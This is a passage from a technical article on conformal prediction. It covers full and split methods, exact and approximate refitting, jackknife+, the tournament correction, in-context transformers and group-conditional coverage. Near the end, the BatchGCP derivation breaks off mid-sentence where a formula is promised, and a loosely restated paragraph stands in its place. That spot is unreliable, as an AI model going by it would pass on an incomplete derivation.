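| Nonlinear, heavy-tailed noise | 500, 490 | 5.95 | 5.89 | −1% |
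| Linear, uneven heavy-tailed noise, correlated features | 500, 490 | 15.55 | 15.03 | −3% |

With 100 points, the full method gave narrower intervals in all three settings, but only the first difference is clearly larger than the noise. The other two are less than two standard errors if we treat the averages as independent. With 500 points and ridge regression, the two methods hardly differed, and the full method took about 1,100 times as long.

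The choice of model mattered far more. In the first high-dimensional setting, Lei and colleagues also ran full conformal prediction with ordinary linear regression, which the split method could not use because 250 training points do not determine 490 coefficients. The resulting intervals had an average width of 8.05. Split conformal prediction with ridge regression gave an average of 3.38 on the same kind of data, close to the 3.29 that someone who knew the true regression function would need. A user with limited computing time would have done better to use it to look for a more suitable model than to run full conformal prediction with linear regression.

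A more consistent benefit of the full method is that its result does not depend on a random split. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that the full method reduces the variance of the interval's endpoints. The simulations support this, at least for small samples. With 100 points, the width of the split intervals varied about twice as much between repetitions as the width of the full intervals. Two analysts who use the same data and the same symmetric, non-random model will also get the same full conformal set, which can matter when others have to reproduce a result.

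Refitting can also make the sets larger. In the four-point example, adding the candidate moves the mean a fifth of the way towards it, so its residual is four fifths of its distance from the old mean. A more flexible model moves further towards the candidate, and one that passes through every training point gives every candidate a residual of zero, so the method keeps them all.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, studied this effect in classification, starting from a pretrained model. The split version used the n further labelled points only to set the threshold, while the full version also fine-tuned the model on them together with the new point and its candidate label. They compared set sizes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and CoraML, a network of documents. With few calibration points, the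 full method gave larger sets. As they added calibration points or reduced the number of features, the gap shrank until the full method gave the smaller sets. They also cite a 2025 result by Zong and Xu that full conformal prediction does not always do better than the split version.

Their explanation separates two effects of the refit. Fine-tuning on the n labelled points usually improves the model, which makes the sets smaller. Adding the candidate pulls the model towards that label, which helps wrong labels get in, although it also shifts the scores of the other points and hence the threshold. The size of the pull has a simple formula if training is Bayesian, meaning that it yields a probability distribution over models instead of a single one. Let P be the probability that a model drawn from this distribution assigns to the candidate label, before the candidate joins the data. Adding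 the candidate reweights each model in proportion to its P, so the average prediction rises from E[P] to E[P²]/E[P]. The increase is

E[P²]/E[P] − E[P] = Var(P)/E[P].

If half of the plausible models give the label a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. Adding one point with that label raises the prediction by 0.32, to 0.82. If all the models agree on 0.5, the prediction stays at 0.5. The added point has a large effect where the data leave the model undetermined, and the effect shrinks as data accumulate.

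The common advice to use full conformal prediction when data are scarce suits simple models, such as a regression with ten features and 100 points, where one more point has little influence. It is much less safe for flexible models, because when data are scarce each candidate value can pull the fit toward itself.

The rank argument also holds if we score each of the n + 1 points with a model fitted to the other n, so that no point influences its own score. The new point's model then stays the same across candidates, but each old point needs a new model for each candidate. This takes n fits per candidate instead of one. For 1,000 inputs, 200 candidates and 500 data points, that is 100 million fits.

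### No added protection for a context or group

Refitting the model still gives only a marginal coverage guarantee. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, adding one point to a large sample barely changes a stable model. With absolute residuals as scores, the full conformal set is then almost the same as the constant-width interval, so coverage is about 98 per cent for easy inputs and 58 per cent for hard ones, whether the model is fitted once or 200,000 times.

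Even with this score, full conformal intervals vary somewhat in width from one input to another. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) lists this adaptability among the advantages that the split method loses by fixing the model. But the width varies because a candidate answer changes the fit more for unusual inputs, so it reflects uncertainty in the fitted model. A group with many examples and very noisy answers gets almost no extra width, even though the constant interval covers such a group too rarely.

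### Coverage for the data at hand

Full conformal prediction also lacks the split method's sample-conditional guarantee, and Bian and Barber proved how bad this can get. For any sample size n of at least 2 and any distribution with continuous inputs, there is a symmetric fitting method for which

P( miscoverage given the data ≥ 1 − 1/n² ) ≥ α − 6√(log n / n).

With a million data points and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.078. So in nearly 8 per cent of datasets the prediction sets would miss almost every new case, and more data would raise that share towards 10 per cent.

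In the split method, the calibration scores are independent draws once the model is fitted, so their quantile stabilizes as their number grows. But the full method computes the scores with a shared model fitted to all the data, so every score depends on every data point. An unlucky dataset can therefore distort all the scores together, and a larger sample may not average this out.

Because the fitting method in the proof is artificial, Bian and Barber also tried a realistic one. They ran ridge regression with a very small penalty on 500 data points with 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 features, and repeated each case 200 times with a target coverage of 90 per cent. With 500 features, the miscoverage of full conformal prediction varied widely and was well above 10 per cent in a large fraction of the runs. With the other numbers of features it stayed near 10 per cent. Regression with almost no penalty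 is least stable when there are about as many coefficients as data points, because small changes in the data then change the fitted coefficients a lot. The split method trained on 250 points, so its critical case was 250 features, yet its miscoverage stayed near 10 per cent there too. An unstable model can therefore make the full method miss its coverage target, whereas the usual effect on the split method is wider intervals.

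Bian and Barber conjectured that stability would be enough to restore the guarantee, and Liang and Barber proved it for absolute residuals. They widen the set slightly, by adding a margin γ to the threshold, and let β be the average change in the prediction at a training point when m − 1 further points join the n + 1 already used. Then, for any δ between 0 and 1, miscoverage given the data is below

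α + 3√( log(1/δ) / (2 min(n, m)) ) + 2(2β/γ)^(1/3)

with probability at least 1 − 3δ − (2β/γ)^(1/3). The cube root makes this a weak bound at ordinary sample sizes. To keep the last term at 0.02, β must be no more than one two-millionth of γ. The result is more useful as a statement about the limit: if the effect of a single added point vanishes as n grows, the user can let γ shrink to zero slowly enough that the guarantee still holds.

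Amann's 2025 result for stable, stochastically bounded scores extends this beyond absolute residuals. In general it also requires slightly widened sets. If the score has a continuous distribution with a bounded density, the sets need no widening and miscoverage given the data converges to α, so the sets do not over-cover either. The result holds for all values of α at once, so a user can choose α after seeing the data.

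Some fitting methods meet such conditions by construction. Nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the answers of the k most similar data points, is stable if k/n approaches zero as n grows, because a left-out point is then unlikely to be among the k nearest. Liang and Barber also list ridge regression and bagging, which averages models fitted to random resamples of the data. The simulation with 500 features shows that ridge regression needs a non-negligible penalty.

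For most modern models, nobody has proved stability, and data cannot prove it. Liang and Barber cite a 2023 result by Kim and Barber that any test that certifies stability without assumptions has little more power than guessing. A user who refits a neural network for every candidate therefore has the marginal guarantee if the training is symmetric, but must either assume coverage for the dataset at hand or check it on fresh data.

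## Cutting the number of refits

For each input, full conformal prediction refits the model many times, changing only one number, the candidate answer. For some models, algebra gives the effect of that change, so the exact set takes very few fits and keeps its coverage guarantee of 1 − α. Other models need an approximation. The guarantee still holds if the approximate set is certain to contain the exact one. A correction that works for any model weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2α, and without any correction the guarantee can fail altogether.

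### Exact formulas for some models

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Let X be the matrix whose n + 1 rows are the old inputs and the new context, and let v(y) = (Y₁, …, Yₙ, y) be the answers, with the candidate in last place. The fitted model's predictions at these n + 1 points are Hv(y), where

H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

H depends on the inputs and on λ but not on the answers, so it is the same for every candidate. The residuals are

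(I − H)v(y) = a + by,

where a = (I − H)(Y₁, …, Yₙ, 0) and b is the last column of I − H. Every residual is therefore a straight line in y, and computing a and b once replaces all the refits.

With absolute residuals as scores, the rank of the new point can change only where its residual is as large as that of some old point i, so that |aₙ₊₁ + bₙ₊₁y| = |aᵢ + bᵢy|. This equation has up to two solutions:

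y = (aᵢ − aₙ₊₁)/(bₙ₊₁ − bᵢ) and y = −(aᵢ + aₙ₊₁)/(bₙ₊₁ + bᵢ).

The algorithm sorts these crossing points (at most 2n) and computes p(y) at each point and once in each gap between neighbours. It keeps the points and gaps where p(y) > α. This gives the exact set, including any separate pieces, without a grid.

The sample mean is a special case, with a constant as the only input and λ = 0. In the earlier example with the data 2, 4, 5 and 9, the residual of the first point is −2 − y/5 and that of the new point is 4y/5 − 4. These have the same absolute value at y = 2 and y = 10. For the points 4, 5 and 9, this happens at 4 and 20/3, at 5, and at 9 and −5/3, respectively. Testing these seven values and the gaps between them gives the set [−5/3, 10], which a grid of whole numbers could not find exactly.

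The formula needs squared-error loss and a value of λ fixed in advance. It extends to kernel ridge regression, which fits nonlinear functions by weighting similarities between inputs. It also works for nearest-neighbour averages, because the inputs alone determine which points are neighbours. If the new context is among the k nearest neighbours of point i, the prediction at point i changes by 1/k for each unit of y; otherwise it does not depend on y. In nearest-neighbour classification, a candidate label can change an old point's score only if the new context is one of that point's neighbours. Each new input then takes n distance calculations and no fit. Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026), in *Approximating full conformal prediction*, credit Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi (2021) with efficient algorithms for such structured models.

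The lasso penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. As long as the same coefficients are non-zero and keep their signs, the fit is linear in y, and the crossing points can be computed as before. When a coefficient enters or leaves the model, the fit becomes a different linear function of y. Jing Lei's 2019 algorithm tracks these changes as y varies. It can start from the fit to the old data, because adding a point that the model already predicts perfectly leaves the fit unchanged. The algorithm therefore replaces the refits with one lasso fit and a series of updates.

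*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* gives timings for both kinds of formula and compares them with jackknife+, which fits the model n times, leaving out one training point each time. Polynomial chaos expansions approximate a slow simulation by a sum of polynomials. The timings are for 1,000 new inputs on a laptop. Ishigami and Borehole are standard test functions with three and eight inputs.

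| Expansion | Test function | Jackknife+ | Full conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms, 200 training points | Ishigami | 0.53 s | 0.63 s |
| All terms, 200 training points | Borehole | 0.47 s | 0.59 s |
| Sparse, 40 training points | Ishigami | 0.50 s | 5.58 s |
| Sparse, 40 training points | Borehole | 1.09 s | 6.72 s |

With least squares, full conformal prediction takes hardly more time than jackknife+. With the lasso path it takes 6 to 11 times as long, though still less than 7 milliseconds per input. The lasso version is not quite exact, because the penalty is chosen on the old data alone, but its coverage was close to the target. A cruder shortcut was to choose the polynomial terms once on the old data and then apply the least-squares formula. Its coverage fell well below the target, because the choice of terms did not treat the old and new data symmetrically.

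In these experiments, the slower method's intervals varied more in width from input to input. Their width had a modest positive correlation with the actual size of the error, whereas the width of the jackknife+ intervals had almost none.

### A slightly larger set from one fit per input

No exact formula is known in general for losses other than squared error. For kernel methods with convex losses, *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS* (Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille, 2026) instead constructs a set that contains the full conformal set. An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the space of functions that a kernel method can fit.

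They place an arbitrary answer z, such as 0, at the new context and fit the model once. For each candidate y, they use this fit to approximate the scores and calculate a bound on the error of each approximation. Let S̃ᵢ(y) be the approximate score of point i and τᵢ(y) its error bound. They keep y if

(1 + number of old points with S̃ᵢ(y) + τᵢ(y) ≥ S̃ₙ₊₁(y) − τₙ₊₁(y)) / (n + 1) > α.

Whenever the exact scores satisfy Sᵢ(y) ≥ Sₙ₊₁(y), this looser inequality holds too. The method therefore keeps every candidate in the full conformal set, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. Reversing the signs of the error bounds gives a second set that lies inside the full conformal set. The approximation adds at most the difference in length between the outer and inner sets, which the user can calculate without computing the exact set.

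The simplest error bound uses the steepest slope ρ of the loss. For absolute residuals it is

τᵢ = ρ√(K(xᵢ, xᵢ)K(x, x)) / (λ(n + 1)),

where K is the kernel and λ the penalty. A heavier penalty or a larger dataset reduces the effect of any one answer on the fit. A second version replaces ρ with a quantity that depends on y and is never larger. A third adds an influence function, which estimates to first order how the fit changes when y replaces z. With a fixed penalty and a bounded kernel, the excess length then shrinks like 1/n² instead of 1/n. This advantage disappears if the penalty itself falls as fast as 1/√n. The third version also needs a loss with three well-behaved derivatives, such as a smoothed form of absolute error.

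In a test with 200 synthetic data points, 100 repetitions and a coverage target of 90 per cent, all versions reached about 90 per cent. The simplest version gave intervals about as long as those from split conformal prediction but took twice as long to compute. The version with the influence function gave the shortest intervals and took 1.41 times as long as a reference method that is given the true answer and fits the model once.

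Because the fit includes the new context, 1,000 inputs need 1,000 fits. The influence function also requires inverting a matrix with n + 1 rows, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of n. Razafindrakoto and colleagues propose setting aside part of the data to choose λ, which keeps the guarantee but gives up some of the advantage over splitting.

These error bounds rely on convexity, which neural networks lack. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* applies influence functions to neural networks, but Razafindrakoto and colleagues point out that this method has no coverage guarantee.

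### Approximations that can lose the guarantee

Approximations that take less computation don't correct for their own error. Most fit the model fully to the old points but only roughly to the new one. The old points' scores are then too small relative to the new point's score, so the method rejects true answers too often.

The most common choice is a grid of candidates. The user fits the model with the candidate rounded to the nearest grid value, then scores the unrounded candidate against that fit. This does little harm if the grid is fine compared with the residuals. But if the model is flexible enough to pass through every training point, all the old residuals are zero, while the new point's residual is its distance from the nearest grid value. The method then rejects every answer that is not exactly on the grid, so coverage of a continuous answer falls to zero. Exact full conformal prediction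 would have kept every candidate.

Root-finding searches for the two values of y where p(y) crosses α. Bisection halves the search range with each fit, so it needs about 8 fits per endpoint to match the precision of a 200-value grid, or 16 fits instead of 200. The result is accurate if p(y) rises to a single peak and then falls, but if the prediction set has two pieces, bisection can stop at the edge of the gap and miss the piece beyond it. For sparse polynomial expansions, *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* warns that bisection may settle on a meaningless solution or diverge, so the paper instead minimises the squared distance from the crossing within a bounded range.

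Another approach fits the model once to the old data and then takes a single gradient step for each candidate, moving the coefficients in the direction that reduces the loss with the new point included. For linear regression with coefficients θ and step size η, the updated coefficients are

θ(y) = θ + (η/(n + 1)) x(y − xᵀθ).

The step multiplies the prediction error at the new point by 1 − η‖x‖²/(n + 1), where η is the step size and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. When η is very small, the factor is close to 1, so the error is almost the same as if the new point had been left out of the data. If η is too large, the factor falls below −1 and the error grows in magnitude.

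With a Bayesian model, the user can avoid refitting. The user draws parameter values from the posterior, their distribution given the old data, and weights each draw by the probability density it assigns to the candidate. The weighted draws would reproduce the refitted model exactly if there were infinitely many of them. In practice the number is finite, and when a candidate is far from the predictions, one or two draws can carry almost all the weight, which makes the scores unreliable.

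Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the grid, the gradient step, the reweighted draws and the crudest approximation, a fit to the old data alone, on simulated linear data with 100 points and between 20 and 100 features. With few features, all four had coverage near the 90 per cent target. As the number of features approached the number of points, their coverage fell far below it.

The size of the drop in coverage depends partly on the step size. With the step size of 10 used in the experiment, the factor for the gradient step is about −1 for 20 features but about −9 for 100, so a smaller step might have lost less coverage. The experiment still shows that good coverage in an easy setting is no evidence of good coverage in a less stable one.

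### Leaving old points out as well

One way to treat old and new points alike again is to score the old points, too, with models fitted without them. Cross-conformal prediction divides the data into K folds and fits K models, each on all the folds but one. It compares each old point's score with the candidate's, computing both with the model that leaves out the old point's fold. It then calculates p(y) from these comparisons as in full conformal prediction and keeps y if p(y) > α. Since none of the models is fitted to the new point, the same K fits work for every candidate and every new input.

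Jackknife+ uses n folds of one point each and absolute residuals. Let f₋ᵢ be the model fitted without point i, and let Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)| be its error at that point. The interval for a new context x runs

- from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of the values f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ, where the brackets mean rounding down,
- to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the values f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.

For the data 2, 4, 5 and 9, the four means with one point left out are 6, 16/3, 5 and 11/3, and the errors on the left-out points are 4, 4/3, 0 and 16/3. Subtracting each error from its mean gives 2, 4, 5 and −5/3, and adding it gives 10, 20/3, 5 and 9. With α = 0.2, the interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest sum, so it is [−5/3, 10], exactly the full conformal set. The two methods agree for the sample mean because comparing the errors of a training point and the test point always gives the same result, whether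 the mean includes both points or leaves both out. For most other models, the two methods differ.

In general, jackknife+ has a weaker guarantee. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved in 2021 that its coverage is at least 1 − 2α, and that cross-conformal prediction with fewer than n folds has coverage of at least 1 − 2α − √(2/n). With 500 points and a nominal level of 90 per cent, these bounds are 80 and about 74 per cent. Coverage in practice is usually close to 1 − α, and in the example it is exactly 80 per cent, although the proven bound is only 60. But a user who needs a proven 90 per cent has to run jackknife+ at a nominal 95.

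The jackknife-minmax uses the same n fits to give a coverage guarantee of 1 − α, with a more cautious interval. The interval runs from the smallest f₋ᵢ(x) minus q to the largest f₋ᵢ(x) plus q, where q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error Rᵢ. In the example, this moves the upper end from 10 to about 11.3.

### The tournament correction

Bhattacharyya and colleagues extend the idea behind jackknife+ to the other approximations. The model can include both the old point and the new one, rather than leave both out, as long as it treats them alike. For a new context x and a candidate y, their method works as follows.

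1. Take one training point i out of the data, which leaves n − 1 points.
2. Bring point i and the new point (x, y) into the model by the same approximation. For example, round both answers to the grid, or include both points through one gradient step.
3. Score both points with the resulting model. The new point wins the comparison if its score is higher.
4. Do this for every training point, and keep y if the new point wins fewer than (1 − α)(n + 1) comparisons.

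If the approximation in step 2 is simply to leave both points out, the result is cross-conformal prediction with n folds.

To prove the guarantee, suppose that y is the true answer and imagine comparing every pair among the N = n + 1 points, as in a tournament where everyone plays everyone. Each comparison has at most one winner. Let w be the number of points that win at least (1 − α)N comparisons. The w points share at most w(w − 1)/2 wins among themselves, so at least one of them has no more than (w − 1)/2 of these. Against the rest it can win at most N − w. Therefore

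(1 − α)N ≤ (w − 1)/2 + N − w, which gives w ≤ 2αN − 1.

The data are exchangeable, so the new point is equally likely to be any of the N points. The method misses the true answer when the new point is one of the w frequent winners, which has probability below 2α.

The factor of two arises because the comparisons use different models. In full conformal prediction, one model scores all the points, so the scores form a single ranking. With 100 points and α = 0.1, only the top 10 can beat 90 or more of the others. When the comparisons use different models, they may not form a single ranking, since A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Nineteen points could then have 90 wins each, by beating all 81 points outside their group and half of the other 18 within it.

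Such cycles should be rare when the fits are stable. Suppose that moving one training point from the ordinary fit to the approximate treatment has probability at most ν of changing the new point's score by more than ε. If the user relaxes each comparison by 2ε, coverage is at least 1 − α − 3√ν. This bound is better than 1 − 2α only if ν is below α²/9, or about 0.001 for a 90 per cent coverage target.

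The uncorrected approximations have a similar guarantee, but it requires a stability assumption that is much harder to meet than the one for the corrected methods. The new point's own score must barely change when the model includes that point only approximately. A flexible model violates this assumption because its prediction at x follows whatever answer it is given there. In simulations with 100 points and 20 features, the condition for the corrected methods held with much smaller values of ε and ν.

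The correction requires a separate base model for each training point, fitted without that point. If point i stayed in the ordinary fit, the model would be fully fitted to it but only roughly fitted to the new point, which is the imbalance that the correction removes. The gradient step needs n fits in total. A grid needs n fits for every grid value and every new input, which is more than full conformal prediction needs on the same grid.

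For Bayesian models, Bhattacharyya and colleagues draw from one posterior instead of running n separate ones. For each i, they randomly reject draws to undo the influence of point i. This requires the density of an observed answer to stay above some positive limit for every parameter value. Linear regression with normal noise and unbounded coefficients has no such limit.

In the simulations where the uncorrected methods failed, all the corrected methods had coverage close to 90 per cent. Each setting had 100 trials with one test point each, so the standard error of these coverage estimates is about 3 percentage points. On data from 442 diabetes patients, the uncorrected methods were already close to their target coverage and, as expected, the correction changed little. With a grid and a 90 per cent target, it raised coverage from 88.8 to 90.1 per cent and average length from 2.82 to 2.89.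 With reweighted posterior draws and an 80 per cent target, coverage was 79.9 per cent and average length 1.86 with or without the correction.

Jackknife+ already gives the same worst-case guarantee with n fits in total. A user would need another reason to correct a grid instead, such as clearly smaller sets, but the diabetes experiments did not compare set sizes between the two methods.

### Leave-one-out models from a single fit

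The n fits of jackknife+ can still be too many for a large dataset. Cong and Liu (2026), in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out*, replace them with one fit and n corrections. Let θ be the coefficients fitted to all the data, and let gᵢ and hᵢ be the first and second derivatives of the loss at point i with respect to the prediction. Let J be the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective. The coefficients without point i are approximately

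θ₋ᵢ ≈ θ + J⁻¹xᵢgᵢ / (1 − hᵢxᵢᵀJ⁻¹xᵢ).

This is one step of Newton's method, which approximates the objective with a quadratic and moves to the quadratic's minimum. For squared error with a ridge penalty, the objective is already quadratic, so the formula is exact. The same inverse of J works for all n points. The approximate coefficients then go into the usual formulas for jackknife+ or jackknife-minmax.

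Earlier work bounded the error of such approximations only at the training inputs. Jackknife+ also needs each reduced model's prediction at the new context, and Cong and Liu prove that the largest error among these n approximate predictions goes to zero as n grows. In the limit of large samples, coverage is therefore at least 1 − 2α for jackknife+ and 1 − α for jackknife-minmax. Their proof assumes independent data with normally distributed inputs, a number of features that grows in proportion to n, and a smooth convex loss with a partly quadratic penalty, none of which the original methods require.

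| Data | Jackknife+ | Approximate version | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 100 points, 50 features | 0.075 s | 0.004 s | 19 times |
| Synthetic, 100 points, 100 features | 0.109 s | 0.008 s | 14 times |
| Synthetic, 100 points, 200 features | 0.185 s | 0.043 s | 4 times |
| Concrete strength | 1.73 s | 0.065 s | 27 times |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 1.66 s | 0.051 s | 33 times |

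The synthetic results in the table are for the stronger of two penalties. With more features, the approximation saves more seconds, but the speed-up factor falls because inverting J becomes the slowest step. Cong and Liu describe the acceleration as greater with more features, which is true only of the seconds saved. The approximate and exact intervals overlapped by more than 99.7 per cent on average in every synthetic setting. This is encouraging, but the test was not hard, because squared error with a nearly quadratic penalty is close to the case where the formula is exact.

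Coverage on the two real datasets was 96.6 and 93.5 per cent respectively, with or without the approximation. These figures are weak evidence about the guarantee, because Cong and Liu trained on the first 80 per cent of each file and tested on the rest instead of splitting at random.

In an idealised linear model with many features, the endpoints of the full conformal, jackknife+ and jackknife-minmax intervals provably converge to the same values, so refitting for every candidate would bring no benefit in large samples.

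The next table gives the number of fits for 1,000 new inputs and 500 data points, with 200 candidate answers for methods that try each candidate separately.

| Method | Model fits | Coverage proved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula for ridge regression | 1, plus an update per input | 1 − α |
| Exact lasso path | 1, plus path updates per input | 1 − α |
| Enclosing set for kernel methods | 1,000 | 1 − α, for convex losses with bounded slope |
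| Grid of candidates | 200,000 | None in general |
| Bisection | About 16,000 | 1 − α only if p(y) has a single peak, up to the search precision |
| One gradient step, or reweighted posterior draws | 1 | None in general |
| Cross-conformal prediction, 10 folds | 10 | 1 − 2α − √(2/n) |
| Jackknife+ | 500 | 1 − 2α |
| Jackknife-minmax | 500 | 1 − α |
| Tournament correction of one gradient step | 500 | 1 − 2α |
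| Tournament correction of a grid | 100 million | 1 − 2α |
| Approximate jackknife+ | 1 | 1 − 2α in the limit, under the assumptions above |

### When refitting is a forward pass

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn a pattern from examples in its input and apply it to a new case without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. "Refitting" such a model with another candidate means changing one answer in the input and running the network again.

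*From predictions to confidence intervals* (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on linear regression. It trained transformers on many random tasks, each with its own coefficients, inputs and noise. In each task, the transformer received n examples and a new input whose answer had been replaced with zero, and learned to predict the missing answer. Earlier research had shown that the simplified attention layers used in these transformers can imitate gradient descent, and that networks with such layers come close to ridge regression on noisy linear data.

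To build a prediction set, the method puts a candidate in place of the missing answer. One forward pass then returns predictions for all n + 1 points, and the absolute residuals give p(y) as usual. The method repeats this for each candidate on a grid, which extended past the range of the observed answers by a quarter of that range on each side. All the candidates and test inputs can run in parallel as one batch.

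The coverage guarantee requires the network's weights to be fixed independently of the data and the network to treat all n + 1 points alike. It does not depend on how well the network imitates ridge regression. The grid still adds some error.

In 1,000 runs with 100 test points each, coverage approached the 90 per cent target as the number of examples grew, much as it did for full conformal prediction with ridge regression. Split conformal prediction with ridge regression varied more when there were few examples. The median computing times were also similar.

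| Examples in the input | Transformer, full conformal | Ridge, full conformal | Ridge, split conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 s | 0.41 s | 0.40 s |
| 100 | 0.32 s | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| 300 | 0.38 s | 0.42 s | 0.43 s |

These times exclude training the transformer, which is done once. They are also weak evidence of a speed advantage. Split conformal prediction needs far fewer ridge fits than the full version yet took just as long, so fixed overheads probably account for most of the time. The crossing-point formula also makes the grid unnecessary for ridge regression. The approach is more useful where no such formula exists and an ordinary refit is slow.

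Huang and colleagues also changed the range of the inputs and the size of the coefficients after training. Coverage stayed near the target, as expected from the symmetry argument, but the p-values moved away from those of ridge regression, so the prediction sets were no longer the same. The two methods disagreed even without these changes, most of all when there were as many examples as features.

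These experiments all used synthetic linear data and attention layers simpler than those in ordinary transformers. The networks also lacked the causal mask that most language models use to keep each position from using later ones. A causal mask would let the last example use all the others and the first use none, so the scores would depend on the order of the examples and the standard proof of coverage would no longer apply.

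## Securing coverage for groups named in advance

In the earlier example, split conformal prediction covered easy inputs 98 per cent of the time and hard ones 58 per cent. A user who can tell beforehand which inputs are hard can correct this by using a different threshold for each group, without refitting the model. This is harder when groups overlap, because an input in two groups has two thresholds.

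### A separate threshold for each group

Mondrian conformal prediction handles groups that do not overlap. It fits the model once, as the split method does, and then calibrates each group separately.

1. Sort the calibration points into their groups. Let n_G be the number in group G.
2. For each group, take as threshold q_G the k-th smallest score in that group, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n_G + 1)⌉.
3. For a new context x in group G, output every candidate y with s(x, y) ≤ q_G.

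The rank argument applies inside each group, so coverage there is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n_G + 1). The argument requires exchangeability only within each group, so a group's share of the new cases can differ from its share of the calibration data.

In the example, errors on the hard inputs have about 2.9 times the standard deviation of errors on the easy ones. If the easy errors have a standard deviation of 1, the single threshold is 2.33. Separate thresholds of 1.64 for the easy inputs and 4.77 for the hard ones give both groups 90 per cent coverage, and the average threshold falls from 2.33 to 2.27.

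A group may also depend on the answer, as in Vovk's spam filter. The method then compares each candidate answer with the threshold for the group the case would belong to if that answer were correct.

The main requirement is enough calibration data in each group. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, the smallest group had 32 calibration points and the largest 355. With a 90 per cent target, average coverage if no scores are tied is 30/33, or 90.9 per cent, in the small group and 90.2 per cent in the large one. (The paper gives 93.0 per cent as the lower bound for the small group, but that figure is the upper bound.) These averages are close, but coverage varies much more between calibration sets when the group is small. By the Beta formula, about 12 per cent of samples of 32 points give coverage below 85 per cent, compared with well under 1 per cent of samples of 355. *Reliable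 Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns about this gap between the promised average and the coverage a user gets.

### Taking the largest threshold where groups overlap

Groups of interest often overlap. For example, a patient can be both over 65 and diabetic. One solution is to run the Mondrian method on cells, one for each combination of memberships. With m groups there can be 2^m cells. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 overlapping groups but 1,024 cells. If the attributes were evenly spread, 15,000 calibration points would give about 7,500 points per group but only about 15 per cell. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, point out that a large group can lose much of its precision when split this way.

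Barber, Candès and their co-authors proposed a method that calibrates a threshold for each group on all of that group's points, including those it shares with other groups. A new input gets the largest threshold among the groups it belongs to. Every member of a group G therefore gets a threshold of at least q_G, the one calibrated for G, so coverage in G is at least 1 − α.

Suppose that 40 per cent of inputs belong only to group A, with scores uniform between 0 and 1. Another 40 per cent belong only to group B, with scores uniform between 0 and 2. The remaining 20 per cent belong to both, and their scores are uniform between 0 and 4. The target is 90 per cent. Two thirds of group A are in A only, so its threshold t solves

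2/3 + (1/3)(t/4) = 0.9,

which gives t = 2.8. The same equation holds for B, because 2.8 also exceeds every score in the B-only region. All inputs therefore get a threshold of 2.8. Coverage is exactly 90 per cent in A and in B, but the inputs that belong to only one group get sets far larger than they need, and coverage in the overlap is only 70 per cent.

The method also over-covers when the group thresholds differ. If scores in the overlap ran from 0 to 2 instead, the thresholds would be 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B. Inputs in the overlap would get the larger threshold, 1.8, which would raise coverage in A to 96.7 per cent. A small group can cause more over-coverage. If it has too few calibration points for a finite threshold, all its members get sets that contain every possible answer, even those that also belong to a large group.

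Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, extend the approach from misses to any bounded loss that cannot increase when the set grows, such as the share of a patient's true diagnoses that the set leaves out. They calibrate a set for each group and output the union, which keeps the guarantee for every group but can be larger than necessary. In their experiments, calibrating the combined set directly sometimes gave smaller sets, but neither approach was always better.

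### The pinball loss and BatchGCP

The largest-threshold method is wasteful because it calibrates each group separately. BatchGCP (Batch Group-Conditional Predictor) fits all the thresholds together. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* as a form of quantile regression, which fits a chosen quantile instead of the mean.

Quantile regression minimises the *pinball loss*. For a threshold t and a score S, this is

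- (1 − α)(S − t) if S > t,
- α(t − S) if S ≤ t.

With a 90 per cent target, each unit by which the threshold falls short of the score costs 0.9, and each unit by which it exceeds the score costs 0.1. If we raise t slightly, the loss falls at rate 1 − α when S > t and rises at rate α when S < t. For scores with a continuous distribution, the slope of the expected loss is therefore

αP(S ≤ t) − (1 − α)P(S > t) = P(S ≤ t) − (1 − α).

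The slope is zero when the score is at most t with probability 1 − α, so the minimiser is the (1 − α)-quantile of the score.

BatchGCP replaces the single number t with a function of the input,

f(x) = f₀(x) + the sum of β_G over all listed groups G that contain x.

Here f₀ is any starting threshold, such as zero or an earlier estimate of how large the scores are at x. The method chooses the coefficients β_G that minimise the expected pinball loss. Changing β_G moves the threshold only for members of G, so the derivative of the expected loss with respect to β_G is

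Suppose a prediction set contains every label whose score is at most a threshold f(X), and let S be the score of the true label. The set then covers the true label when S ≤ f(X). For any group G with P(X ∈ G) > 0 and target coverage 1 − α, E[1{X ∈ G}(1{S ≤ f(X)} − (1 − α))] = P(X ∈ G) × (P(S ≤ f(X) | X ∈ G) − (1 − α)). If the left side is zero for every group named in advance, each of those groups has coverage of exactly 1 − α.

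At the minimum, this derivative is zero for every listed group. The true answer is in the prediction set exactly when S ≤ f(X), so coverage in every listed group is exactly 1 − α on the distribution the method was fitted to. This holds however the groups overlap, and even if f₀ is a poor guess.

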